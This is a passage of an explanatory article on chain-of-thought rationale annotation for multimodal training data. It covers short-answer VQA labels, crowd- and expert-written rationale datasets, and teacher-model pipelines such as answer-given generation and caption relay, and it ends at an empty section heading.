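# Chain-of-Thought Annotation for Multimodal Training Data

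## Short answers, rationales and how vision-language models are trained

Chain-of-thought annotation adds written reasoning to training examples that would otherwise contain only a question and its answer. In multimodal data, where the question is about an image, the reasoning has to connect what the image shows to the answer, for instance by stating which bars a chart contains and how many there are. People write some of this text and fixed templates produce some, but in the largest recent datasets a strong AI model (the teacher) generates it to train a weaker one (the student).

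### The model, the record and the training

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, which has three parts. A visual encoder converts the image into numerical features, a connector maps those features into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model produces the response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model that are already trained. They first train the connector on images paired with text, and then train the model on questions and instructions about images, with example responses. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), LLaVA was among the first models of this kind, and its developers generated 150,000 such examples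 synthetically.

A record for visual question answering holds an image, a question about it and an answer. *HoneyBee* (Bansal, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a triple (I, Q, A). The answer A is usually a word, a number, a phrase or an option letter, called a "short answer" from here on. A rationale adds written steps or reasons that connect the image and question to the answer. *HoneyBee* writes this added text as C = [S; P], where S is the steps and P is the answer they arrive at. P may differ from A, and an answer-match filter keeps a rationale only if the two agree.

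In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the example responses in its training data. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token in the response, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. A response of "14" trains the model only on that number, while a rationale trains it on every token of the reasoning and then the answer. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using 400,000 long rationales in this way.

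Reinforcement learning on answers needs no example reasoning. The model writes its own reasoning and earns a reward when its final answer is correct. *MMFineReason* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt each question 16 times and judges each attempt against a baseline set by the whole group's results. Developers often run this stage after fine-tuning, sometimes with questions from the same source. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), one source supplies about 50,000 records with rationales for fine-tuning and about 30,000 for reinforcement learning. Short answers are therefore useful in reinforcement learning even when they make poor fine-tuning examples, because a program can check the model's final answer against them.

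### Why the original labels are short

The short-answer labels were originally meant for checking models' answers. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 760,000 questions on photographs and clip-art scenes and had ten people answer each one. Their instructions asked for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". A model's answer scored min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer, so one match earned a third of a point and three or more earned full marks. The researchers rejected softer measures because word-similarity scores tend to group "left" with "right", and translation measures compare runs of several words, which are rare in a dataset where 89.32% of the answers on photographs are a single word.

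People also agree more easily on one-word answers. By the same measure, human answers in the VQA dataset reached 95.77% on yes/no questions, 72.67% on questions that called for neither yes/no nor a number, and only 21.50% on questions beginning with "why". The last figure reflects both real disagreement and differences in wording, since exact matching treats "happy" and "joyful" as different answers. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how much wording matters. Two crowdworkers answered each of its human-written questions about charts, and their answers matched exactly in 61.04% of cases. When the researchers checked 500 of them by hand and allowed typos and variants such as "3$" for "3 dollars", agreement was 78.55%. Those answers were only a word or a number, and two people's step-by-step accounts of the same chart would almost never match.

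Early models also could not produce longer answers. The best model of Agrawal and colleagues picked one of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the dataset, which together covered 82.67% of all the answers people had given. According to *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a list of that length covers every answer in two other datasets of the period, DAQUAR and COCO-QA, but only 65% of those in Visual Genome, where answers are more varied. Dua, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2020) point out in *Beyond VQA* that one-word labels allowed researchers to treat answering as classification. Classification fails when an answer has to be worked out. A classifier that scored at least 80% on the synthetic charts of an earlier dataset scored 4.8% when Masry and colleagues tested it on their own questions, many of which ask for sums or differences.

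The resulting labels are very short. *Visual Dialog* (2016) reports a mean answer length of 1.1 words in the VQA dataset and 2.0 in Visual7W, another early collection, with only 3.8% of VQA answers longer than two words. The second version of VQA also averages 1.1 words, according to *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (2022). Answers are short partly because people ask for specific facts about pictures, and partly because explanations take more effort to write. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), writing out how one counted the bars in a chart is far more cumbersome than writing down the total.

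These test sets later became training material. *MAmmoTH-VL* (2024) attributes the weakness of vision-language models at reasoning largely to instruction data that developers had repurposed from academic question-answering sets with phrase-length answers. Models can learn to be brief from such data. Liu and colleagues show an exchange in which a user asks InstructBLIP, whose training mixed short labels with longer responses, "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail," and the model replies only "yes". They blame prompts that left the desired format unclear and the decision to train only a small component of the model. Their remedy was to append "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to questions with short labels, which lets the model learn to be brief on request.

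Reuse has since grown in scale. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) converted more than 200 public datasets into one corpus of 24 million chat-format samples. The corpus has 9.5 billion answer tokens over 89 million turns, or about 107 tokens a turn. That average includes captions and transcribed pages, so it is a poor estimate of the length of a typical answer to a question.

### One record in two versions

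Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bar chart from ChartQA, which they use as both an example of training data and a test case. The chart shows long-term price changes for food commodities, with one horizontal bar for each, and the label is "14".

| Field | Record with a short answer | Record with a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Bar chart of food commodity prices | The same chart |
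| Question | How many food items are there in the figure? | The same question |
| Response to learn | 14 | The vertical axis names one food for each bar. Counting them: 1 lamb, 2 corn, 3 barley, 4 rye, 5 beef, 6 wheat, 7 coffee, 8 tea, 9 peanuts, 10 palm oil, 11 pork, 12 rice, 13 sugar, 14 cocoa. No bars remain, so the chart shows 14 food items. Answer: 14 |

The rationale that Zhang and colleagues print breaks off after beef. The other names in the table come from two attempts at the same chart by one of their models. Each attempt lists 13 foods. One omits sugar and the other omits tea, so together they name 14 foods, matching the label.

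A student given the first version can't tell how the answer 14 was reached. It could come from counting the bars, reading a number printed somewhere on the chart, guessing that charts like this one have a dozen or so bars, or remembering this image. The second version identifies what to count (the names on the vertical axis, rather than years or gridlines) and gives a procedure that would work on another chart.

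There is a further difference, which the training objective makes plain. For a response of T tokens, supervised fine-tuning raises the sum

log p(c₁ | I, Q) + log p(c₂ | I, Q, c₁) + … + log p(c_T | I, Q, c₁, …, c_{T−1}).

With the short answer, the sum has one or two terms, and the model must get from the image to "14" in one step. With the rationale, the final "14" comes after a numbered list, so the model can predict it mostly by copying the last number. The visual work moves to earlier tokens, such as the "tea" that follows "coffee", which the model can get right only by reading the chart or guessing well. The training experiment of Zhang and colleagues suggests that models mostly do not learn such a procedure from short answers alone.

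A longer response also leaves more room for mistakes. A short answer such as "14" is either right or wrong, but a rationale can also skip a bar, misread a name, or list the names correctly and then miscount them. All of these errors happen in practice. In the attempt that leaves out sugar, the model lists 13 foods but gives the total as 12, which adds a counting error to the perception error. In the attempt that leaves out tea, the count of 13 is correct for the list but wrong for the chart. An earlier version of the model listed ten foods and counted nine. These errors come from a student model, and a stronger teacher will make fewer, but model-written rationales can bring the same kinds of error into a dataset. Some would pass an answer-match filter, since a rationale that omits tea and counts sugar twice still reaches 14.

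### Three things that go by the name of rationale

A justification comes after the answer. Dua and colleagues built a system that generates an answer and then a rationale to defend it, so the answer in the first pass cannot depend on the rationale. In a second pass, the system revises the answer in light of that rationale. For the food chart, a justification might read "14, because the vertical axis lists 14 foods".

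A derivation, like the one in the table above, comes before the answer, so the model has the derivation in its context when it produces the answer. Zhang and colleagues explicitly instructed the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, not to state an answer at the beginning.

A reasoning trace is a long model-written rationale that may include checks, doubts and corrections. On the food chart, a model might reach a total of 13, recheck the axis, find that it left out tea and change the total to 14. Bansal and colleagues say their rationales include planning, self-verification and self-reflection. Lin and colleagues instruct their teacher model to extract the information in the image, set up the problem, solve it and validate the solution. Special markers separate this reasoning from the final answer so a program can find and check the answer.

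A rationale's position in the text does not show how it was generated. In answer-given generation, the teacher receives the correct short answer and writes a rationale that leads to it. Zhang and colleagues used this method and told the teacher not to mention that its finding agreed with the reference answer. The resulting text reads as a derivation, although the teacher had the answer from the start. The SAIL-VL2 developers also supplied the answer. In answer-withheld generation, the teacher solves the question without the answer, and the developers keep only the attempts that reach the correct one. Bansal and colleagues gave their teacher only the image and the question, and prepared filtered versions of their source datasets by discarding rationales that ended in a wrong answer.

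Grounding and faithfulness are easy to confuse with correctness. Grounding links a statement in a rationale to the part of the image that supports it, as when "8 tea" comes with the location of the eighth bar. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the model's answer. A list of 14 foods could be accurate in every entry but still unfaithful if the model would have answered 14 whatever the list contained.

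Length separates the kinds fairly well.

| Text | Dataset | Length | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | VQA | mean 1.1 words | *Visual Dialog* |
| Answer | VCR (commonsense questions) | mean 7.55 words | Dua and colleagues |
| Answer | Data of Zhang and colleagues | typically under 5 tokens | Zhang and colleagues |
| Rationale | Data of Zhang and colleagues | peak near 100 tokens | Zhang and colleagues |
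| Rationale | OpenMMReasoner | median 180, mean 675 tokens | Lin and colleagues |
| Rationale | HoneyBee | median 972, mean 1,063 tokens | Lin and colleagues |
| Rationale | MMFineReason | median 2,038, mean 2,910 tokens | Lin and colleagues |

The figures for Zhang and colleagues are approximate, since their text gives lengths in tokens while the axis of their histogram is in words. The gap between median and mean in OpenMMReasoner shows that most of its rationales are brief and a minority are very long. Length also varies by subject. In MMFineReason, the average runs from 1,262 tokens for general questions and text reading to 4,810 for puzzles and games, where the teacher often tries out a rule and tests each option against it. A large token count doesn't prove that the reasoning is better, since the teacher may only be writing at length.

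### Training on rationales and prompting for them

Prompting a model can also produce a rationale. A prompt changes the input for a single response, whereas training on rationales changes the model's parameters and so its behaviour on later questions. Zhang and colleagues tried prompting alone on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, whose training data contained very few rationales. The model averaged 61.2 over eleven benchmarks with direct answering, which means giving the answer without writing out any reasoning first. When they prompted it to reason first, the average fell to 48.7.

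Much of that loss occurred because the model didn't follow the format. Of five sampled responses to the food chart, one was a refusal, three answered before explaining, and one described the chart without answering. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on a small set of examples, including 450 rationales, which was enough to teach it the format but little else. The average score with written reasoning recovered to 58.4, compared with 60.9 for direct answering. On the food chart, the model now listed and counted as asked, and reached 14 in 3 of 32 attempts.

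A stronger model can improve just from being asked to reason first. With prompts tuned for each mode, GPT-4o's score rose from 79.6 to 84.7 on ChartQA when it reasoned before answering, and from 54.8 to 63.4 on MathVista, a test of mathematics in visual settings. But its score fell from 78.1 to 75.4 on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs. So LLaVA-NeXT-8B's sharp drop in accuracy reflects what that model had learned to write and is not evidence that written reasoning lowers accuracy in general.

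## Rationales written by people

Training a model to write out its reasoning requires examples of written reasoning, and people wrote most of these until strong teacher models appeared. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations, most of them text-only, and found that people had produced the explanations in more than 90%. The subjects include commonsense questions, arcade games and driving, with one dataset, BDD-X, containing about 26,000 crowd-written explanations of how a vehicle is driven. In almost every case, annotators explain why a given label is right rather than work out the answer themselves.

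### Explaining an answer that already exists

VQA-X adds explanations to part of the VQA dataset. Many VQA questions have answers that need little explanation, such as the color of a banana. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) therefore chose questions that earlier raters had judged a person must be at least nine years old to answer. They also included pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. For example, if one meal is healthy and the other is not, a good explanation has to name the food on the plate.

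Annotators saw the image, the question and the answer. The researchers asked them for a sentence or clause that could follow the word "because", according to *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2017), a short early account of the project. For the question "Can these people arrest someone?" and the answer "yes", the explanation is "Because they are Vancouver police". Each training question has one explanation and each validation or test question has three, for a total of 41,817 explanations of 32,886 question-answer pairs.

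ACT-X applies the same idea to photographs of people doing things. Annotators saw each photograph with its correct label, one of 397 activities, and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because…". The completion had to use at least ten words and avoid naming the activity. Each of the 18,030 images has three explanations.

For some images, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, also outlined the objects or regions that most clearly justified the answer. Park and colleagues argue that outlines are better evidence than recordings of where people look, because someone asked for the name of a restaurant may look at several other buildings before finding it. Each dataset has 6,000 of these outlines, all on validation and test images, so they served to check which parts of an image a model attends to, not to train it.

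*A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022) has 24,903 questions that need outside knowledge as well as the picture. The researchers had 437 workers write questions, then rejected 37,687, or 60% of those written by qualified workers. Many of the rejected questions only required naming, counting or giving the colour of an obvious object. The rationales came from a separate task with its own qualifying test. Workers saw the question and answer options, and first had to confirm the correct answer or give a different one. The researchers dropped questions on which workers disagreed. Workers then explained in one or two simple sentences why the answer was right, including any necessary facts not shown in the picture. The researchers collected three rationales for each question because people can give quite different good reasons when a question depends on knowledge.

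The confirmation step addresses a weakness in projects of this kind, which usually assume that the person writing the explanation agrees with the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite studies of several text tasks in which that assumption was wrong. An annotator who doubts the answer can only guess at a reason for it. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having the same person supply both the answer and the explanation or, where that is impossible, asking whoever writes the explanation whether the answer looks right.

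### Writing the question, answer and rationale together

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) used the first of those methods, and *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) describes the process in unusual detail. The images are stills from films. Object-detection software found and numbered the people and things in each still, and the researchers kept stills with at least three confident detections. A classifier trained on people's ratings then filtered out dull stills.

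A worker on Mechanical Turk saw the still, with its objects numbered, and captions describing the film clip, then wrote one to three questions about the still, each with an answer and a rationale. Workers referred to people and objects by number, which avoids phrases like "the man on the left in the white shirt" and ties the words to a region of the image. For a still of a server bringing food to a table of diners, a worker answered that person 1 ordered the pancakes and gave the rationale that person 4 is pointing at person 1 while looking at the server.

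The submission form rejected questions shorter than four words, answers shorter than three and rationales shorter than five. It also required an average of at least one numbered object per triplet of question, answer and rationale. Some workers still invented detailed stories with little connection to the image. The researchers then made workers rate each of their own answers as likely (above 75%), possible or unlikely (below 25%). The ratings are not used in the finished task, but having to give them discouraged far-fetched answers.

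To qualify, workers had to pass an exam with multiple-choice questions and a written sample, which the paper's first author marked by hand. The first author also reviewed submissions every 48 hours and sent workers general feedback. Reviewing and giving feedback took so much time that the team began paying its best workers $0.40 to comment in detail on a colleague's submission, covering about one task in fifty. Workers lost access if the quality of their work dropped.

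Workers were paid $0.22 per triplet, which they said came to between $8 and $25 an hour, or about 30 to 100 seconds per triplet. They still reported feeling "drained" by the standard expected of them. At that rate, the full set of about 290,000 triplets would cost roughly $64,000 before exams, reviews and platform fees. A research group could afford this, but each rationale is only about a sentence long.

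### Reusing school material and filling in templates

ScienceQA has longer explanations because they came from existing school problems and were not written for the dataset. Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Learn to Explain*, downloaded science problems from IXL Learning, an online platform for schools, and used simple rules to separate each one into its question, image, options, answer, lecture and solution. They removed duplicates and faulty questions by hand and reformatted the text with scripts. Experts then corrected mistakes the team found while browsing the result. The reported pay of about $6 an hour was for people who answered the test questions so that the team could measure human performance.

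A lecture gives the general knowledge needed for a type of problem, and an explanation applies it to the particular question. For a picture of a baby opening a cabinet, the lecture defines a force as a push or a pull. The explanation is that the baby's hand applies a force that opens the door, and that this force is a pull because its direction is toward the hand. This explanation is close to a full derivation, presumably because it was originally meant to teach a child.

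Of the 21,208 questions, 17,798 have a lecture, but there are only 261 different lectures, so each appears about 68 times on average. Only 48.7% of the questions have an image. IXL keeps the copyright, and the dataset is available only for non-commercial use.

*CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) produced rationales without human writers. It started from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated pictures that each show three to ten boxes, balls and cylinders. Every picture comes with a scene graph, which lists all the objects, their properties and their relative positions. Every question is also expressed as a small program, with steps such as keeping only the red objects, finding what is to the left of them and counting the result. Running the program on the scene graph gives the answer.

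To produce an explanation, Salewski and colleagues ran the program and recorded the objects that each step returned. They then dropped properties irrelevant to the question and put the rest into a sentence template. For example, one question mentions a purple metallic ball and asks how many cyan objects are to its right. The answer is 1, and the explanation is that a cyan cylinder lies to the ball's right, which anyone with the scene graph could verify. The researchers varied synonyms and the order of objects to get 3.6 million explanations for about 850,000 questions.

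CLEVR-X's explanations are correct by construction, as long as the scene graph and the program are correct. The researchers had to skip only 29 questions because of malformed programs. But the whole collection uses 96 different words, compared with 10,315 in VQA-X by the same count, and none of its explanations depend on knowledge of the world. Its templates could not explain, as a VQA-X annotator could, that a photograph looks like the early 1950s because of the design of the cars.

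Correct explanations were not always easy to follow. Salewski and colleagues asked workers to choose between a complete explanation and one with a necessary object missing. The workers chose correctly in 92.19% of cases overall, but in only 77% when the question compared two counts.

### What the protocols produce

| Dataset | What the writer started from | Mean length of rationale |
|---|---|---|
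| VQA-X | Image, question and someone else's answer | 8.6 words |
| A-OKVQA | Question and options, after confirming the answer | 11.0 words |
| ACT-X | Image and correct activity label | 14.0 words |
| VCR | The writer's own question and answer | 16.8 words |
| CLEVR-X | Scene graph and question program (template, no writer) | 21.5 words |
| ScienceQA | School problem with its solution | 47.7 words, plus a lecture averaging 125.1 words |

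The figures for VCR and A-OKVQA come from Schwenk and colleagues, and the others come from each dataset's developers. Small differences between the figures mean little, since Salewski and colleagues report 10.6 words for VQA-X and its developers report 8.6.

Apart from those in ScienceQA, these rationales are short justifications. Listing and counting all the foods in the ChartQA example takes about fifty words, and none of the crowd-work protocols required anything like that. Even CLEVR-X, which has a complete record of the steps, omits some to keep the sentences readable. If a program finds a small cube and a large cube of the right colour and then keeps only the large one, the explanation mentions only the large one.

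An experiment by Schwenk and colleagues gives some idea of how much a human rationale adds beyond the answer. Their best model, GPV-2, got 53.7% of the multiple-choice test questions right, and 67.2% when they added a human rationale to the question. When they masked the correct answer wherever it appeared in the rationale, the score was 58.3%, so about two-thirds of the gain disappeared. Some of that loss may be due to the damage that masking does to a sentence, but it fits with the annotators' task of defending an answer they already knew.

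### Quality problems and the controls used against them

People leave out steps that seem obvious to them. One A-OKVQA question asks what flavour the fruit on a pizza would add, and the answer is "sweet". The human rationale, "Most fruits are sugary", doesn't mention that there is fruit on this pizza or what kind it is, and it doesn't connect sugary with sweet. The first omission is more serious for training a vision-language model, because identifying the fruit is the only step that requires looking at the picture.

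Minimum lengths are a crude remedy for this. The ten-word rule may be part of the reason ACT-X explanations are longer than those in VQA-X, but writers can meet a word count with padding. VCR's requirement to mention numbered objects is better targeted, since it makes the writer refer to something in the image. But it requires only one mention per triplet, and that mention need not be in the rationale.

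Writers also differ in what they count as an explanation. Salewski and colleagues found that some VQA-X explanations merely describe the image, while others reason from outside knowledge. They also found misspellings, which leave a model with several spellings of the same word to learn. Some of the variation is legitimate, and collecting several rationales per question, as in A-OKVQA, at least lets users of the dataset see it.

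Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2023), in *HL Dataset*, tried to separate shared interpretations from personal ones. They showed each of 14,997 photographs to three workers and asked where it was taken, what the person in it was doing and why. The "rationales" therefore describe the motives of the people pictured rather than reasons for an answer, and they average 6.8 tokens. For a photograph of a woman and a boy sitting in the snow outside a cabin, one worker wrote "they want to have a good time together". Independent workers then rated how likely each description was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average across all three questions was 4.47, so other people found most of the guesses reasonable.

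They also selected workers by agreement. A small group of carefully briefed participants annotated some images first, and their agreement with one another gave a reference value, α_gold. For each candidate w, the researchers added that person's annotations to the group's and recalculated the agreement as α_w. They accepted the candidate if

r = α_w / α_gold > 0.5.

This removes careless workers without anyone having to read their answers, though it could also remove someone who interprets a picture in an unusual but defensible way.

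Generic statements are the third common problem. In e-SNLI-VE, where the task is to decide whether an image supports a sentence, one explanation reads "If a woman holds a child she is holding a child". In a text-only set of commonsense questions, the misspelled explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" appears with 529 different questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single annotator was probably responsible. They recommend limiting how much any one person writes, and note that workers on e-SNLI, a text-only dataset, wrote an average of 860 explanations each.

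However, careful annotators can also write repetitive explanations. e-SNLI had explanations rewritten if they matched any of 56 uninformative sentence patterns, but the finished dataset still largely follows 28 patterns. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that explanations for some tasks have a regular structure. They advise running a pilot study first and, if people's explanations are structured, building that structure into the annotation form.

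Software now provides many of these controls. CROWDAQ, a platform that Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with CROWDAQ*, lets researchers set exams, reject submissions that break a rule and monitor workers' hourly earnings. In a typical exam, a candidate gets ten questions drawn at random from a pool of twenty and has three chances to score above 80%, without being told which answers were wrong. The exams are multiple-choice so that the software can mark them, which means they test whether people can recognise a good explanation but not whether they can write one. For that reason, marking the written part of the VCR exam by hand was worthwhile.

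Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having a second person edit each explanation instead of just accepting or rejecting it. They cite VQA-E as a warning against skipping human review. Its developers automatically converted image captions into about 270,000 explanations, which later researchers found notably less plausible than those in VCR.

### Where people still write or correct rationales

Medicine is the clearest case for human-written rationales in 2025 and 2026. Hospitals produce many images with diagnoses and reports, but the reports give radiologists' conclusions and leave out most of their reasoning. *Citrus-V* (2025) reports that public medical datasets rarely include step-by-step rationales, and that the few available seldom follow how radiologists actually reason. Its developers had a model write the missing reasoning from radiologists' reports and marked image regions. Other teams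 have had doctors supply it.

The largest of these projects is *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long et al., 2026), a collection of 103,592 spoken rationales for 50,312 chest X-rays. The participants were 501 radiologists, fellows and residents from 71 countries. Each opened an X-ray in a web browser and reasoned aloud while dragging the cursor over the areas they were discussing. The software transcribed the speech and linked each part to the cursor's position. Participants had a general framework covering observations, possible diagnoses and doubts, and they corrected the transcript before submitting it.

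With a cursor instead of eye-tracking, participants didn't need special equipment or have to travel to a laboratory. The researchers acknowledge that this method records only where people chose to point. They wanted human reasoning in part because models' rationales often sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

The median rationale is 117 words long and took 5.3 minutes to produce. The mean time was 6.9 minutes, which adds up to nearly 12,000 hours for the whole collection. Residents, who are still in training, produced 56% of the rationales.

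CheXthought also differs from the crowd-work datasets in that participants read the X-rays themselves. Between 2 and 36 people interpreted each image independently, and their conclusions often differed from the original report. By the researchers' measure, agreement with the report averaged 29.4% for rationales that mentioned the patient's clinical context and 24.9% for those that did not. The report is only one radiologist's opinion, so disagreement with it is not necessarily an error. This complicates the use of an answer-match filter, which would discard much expert reasoning because it disagreed with another expert.

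*S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller and more tightly structured project on dementia. Three doctors from different institutions annotated about 12,000 slices from brain scans. They selected slices that showed relevant changes, drew boxes around the affected regions, wrote short notes on what was abnormal, such as shrinkage of the hippocampus, and graded it on standard clinical scales. They worked separately first, then had to agree on a final version. Each rationale goes from location to description to grade to diagnosis, much like the built-in structure that Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend.

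Le-Duc and colleagues chose doctors because machine-written medical rationales often contain errors or irrelevant material, and usually do not link statements to specific parts of the image. The work took about 2,100 hours of expert time, or around ten minutes per image. VCR workers, who did not need medical degrees, took less than two minutes to write a question, an answer and a rationale. The 12,000 images come from only 64 patients, so the dataset covers far fewer cases than the number of images suggests.

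Experts also write rationales for benchmarks. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) introduces MedThinkVQA, a radiology benchmark built from real cases with several images each. Its expert-written reasoning includes findings for individual images, a summary that combines them and a discussion of possible diagnoses. Researchers can compare a model's reasoning with the experts' to look for where the model went wrong.

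It is cheaper to have a model write the rationales and an expert check a sample. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) describes a set of model-written rationales for locating findings in sequences of medical images. One medical expert read 2,000 of them, checking that each was clinically plausible, fitted the images and the task, and agreed with the target. The expert accepted 1,965, or 98.25% (95% confidence interval 97.58% to 98.74%). The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the expert's own mistakes, which can't be estimated with only one reviewer. The 35 rejected rationales all had errors in their reasoning but gave the correct box around the finding. The model had received the annotated box before writing, so a check of the box alone would have accepted all 35.

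## Rationales written by models, and how they compare with human ones

The kinds of mistakes in a model-written dataset depend largely on whether the model has the answer and can see the image when it writes the rationales. Developers use four main arrangements.

| Route | Writer | Sees the image | Has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-given generation | A stronger vision-language model | Yes | Yes |
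| Answer-withheld generation | A stronger vision-language model | Yes | No |
| Caption relay | A text-only reasoning model | No, only a description | No |
| Self-written rationales | The student itself | Yes | Usually not |

### Giving the teacher the answer

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o questions and answers from nine existing datasets and had it write 193,000 rationales. In one example, the image shows a signpost, the question is "How to get to Tech Camps?" and the answer is "turn right". GPT-4o's rationale identifies the green sign with a white border and explains that its arrow points right, so this is the way to go.

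Nearly half of the rationales concern documents, infographics and text in photographs. The rest cover charts, diagrams, mathematics, science and general knowledge. Two of the sources, A-OKVQA and ScienceQA, already had human rationales, but the researchers generated new ones.

The advantage of this method is that it can produce a rationale for any labelled record, even if the teacher would have answered the question wrongly. Zhang and colleagues discarded records in which GPT-4o ended with a different answer from the one supplied, but a teacher that has been given the answer can easily end with it.

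Suppose the teacher overlooks tea on the food chart from ChartQA and reads only 13 names. Without the answer in its prompt, it would conclude 13, and an answer-match filter would remove the record. With "14" in the prompt, a rationale ending in 13 becomes unlikely, and the teacher can easily reach 14 in other ways. It can list wheat twice, the second time as "winter wheat". It can add oats, which is plausible but has no bar on this chart. It can also skip the list and write that counting the bars gives 14. All of these rationales match the label, and a student trained on them learns to name foods that aren't there or to state a count without counting.

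One question in OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that need outside knowledge, asks what type of cat is lying on a wooden platform. The label is "domestic shorthair". In *Advancing Large Multi-modal Models with Explicit Chain-of-Reasoning and Visual Question Generation* (2024), GPT-4 writes reasoning steps with and without the answer, and scores each step's uncertainty from 1 to 10. Without the answer, it notes that Russian blues, Chartreux and domestic shorthairs can all have short grey fur, and that the picture doesn't show the features that distinguish them, so the breed is uncertain (score 10). With the answer, it gives the same lack of distinctive features as the reason for calling the cat a domestic shorthair (score 2).

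The comparison is imperfect because a single prompt asked GPT-4 for both versions and told it to write one as if it did not have the answer. Still, the uncertain version describes the photograph more accurately, and an answer-match filter would discard it and keep the confident one.

### Withholding the answer

HoneyBee's teacher model wrote its rationales without seeing the answers. If such a teacher missed tea in the food chart, its rationale would pass the filter only if a second mistake happened to cancel the first.

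This protection reduces coverage of hard questions. If the teacher reaches the right answer with probability p, one usable rationale takes 1/p attempts on average. A question it gets right one time in twenty therefore needs about twenty attempts, compared with just over one for a question it gets right nine times in ten. With a fixed budget, developers get plenty of rationales for easy questions and few for hard ones, where a student probably needs them most.

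Traces that reach the right answer by luck also pass an answer check, however poor their reasoning. A teacher that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. In eight random attempts at a yes/no question, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6%. The problem is worse when most questions have the same answer. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that "yes" is the answer to 97.6% of the yes/no questions in RSRCC, an image dataset whose records in one recent training corpus all contain reasoning traces. Almost any trace that ended in "yes" would match the label, whether or not it drew on the image.

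### Reasoning from a description

Some of the strongest reasoning models accept only text. To use one as a teacher, developers have another model describe the image and pass the description on. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, built a dataset called VLAA-Thinking with a caption relay of six steps:

1. The researchers collect images, questions and short answers from existing datasets.
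2. GPT-4o writes a detailed caption for each image. Where a dataset has a more exact description, the researchers add it. For the computer-generated scenes of CLEVR-Math, for instance, they supply the instructions for drawing the scene.
3. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, receives the caption, the question and any extra description, and writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
4. GPT-3.5 Turbo removes phrases that refer to a caption, so that the text reads as if the writer had looked at the image. The researchers drop a record if the rewriting changes the length by more than 15 words.
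5. An automatic verifier compares the answer with the original label, and only correct records stay.
6. The researchers put traces that contain moments of self-correction into a set for reinforcement learning, because they take these as a sign of a hard question. The other traces go into the fine-tuning set.

The losses vary a great deal between datasets.

| Dataset | Records at the start | Records after the relay | Share kept |
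|---|---|---|---|
| ArxivQA (figures from scientific papers) | 54,399 | 51,348 | 94% |
| Math PUMA (mathematics problems) | 30,000 | 26,672 | 89% |
| DocVQA (documents) | 10,194 | 8,206 | 80% |
| CLEVR-Math (generated scenes) | 35,000 | 28,018 | 80% |
| ALLaVA-LAION (open-ended questions) | 47,066 | 18,123 | 39% |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 20,523 | 6,528 | 32% |

VizWiz lost the most. Blind people took its photographs to ask about things around them, and many of the images are blurred or cut off the object in question, so captions often lack the detail needed to answer. The loss in ALLaVA-LAION may be due more to checking, since open-ended answers are harder to match to a reference. These counts cover the whole pipeline, so they can't show how much of the loss came from poor captions, faulty reasoning, heavy rewriting or a strict verifier.

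Chen and colleagues left GeoQA170K, a set of geometry problems, out of the fine-tuning data because the captions persistently contained hallucinations. A caption of a geometric figure has to state which lines meet and how large each angle is. If one statement is wrong, DeepSeek-R1 receives a different problem from the one in the figure, and it may solve that problem correctly. The team still used 6,499 of these questions for reinforcement learning, which needs no rationales.

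Of the 126,413 records in the finished fine-tuning set, 46,969 use images from COCO and Visual Genome and did not go through the relay. The researchers took these records from LLaVA-CoT, an earlier reasoning dataset.

An older experiment suggests how much a caption can leave out. In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on ScienceQA. With text only, it got 78.57% of the test questions right. Adding captions raised this to 79.37%, and adding numerical features computed from the image raised it to 85.31%. Captioning models are now much better, but a caption still includes only some of what the image contains. If a caption of the food chart mentions "lamb, corn and other commodities", the reasoner cannot work out the number of bars from it. If the caption states that there are 14, the reasoner only has to copy the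 number, and the student gets no example of counting.

The rewriting step also hides where the text came from. For datasets with captions and object boxes, the 2024 paper with the cat example used a version of GPT-4 that could not see images. The prompt included instructions to write as if looking at a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and not to use the words "caption", "description" or "bounding box". The resulting steps often start with "I observe". Readers cannot tell from such a record that the model never saw the image, which makes faulty captions harder to find later.

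### Models that write their own training data

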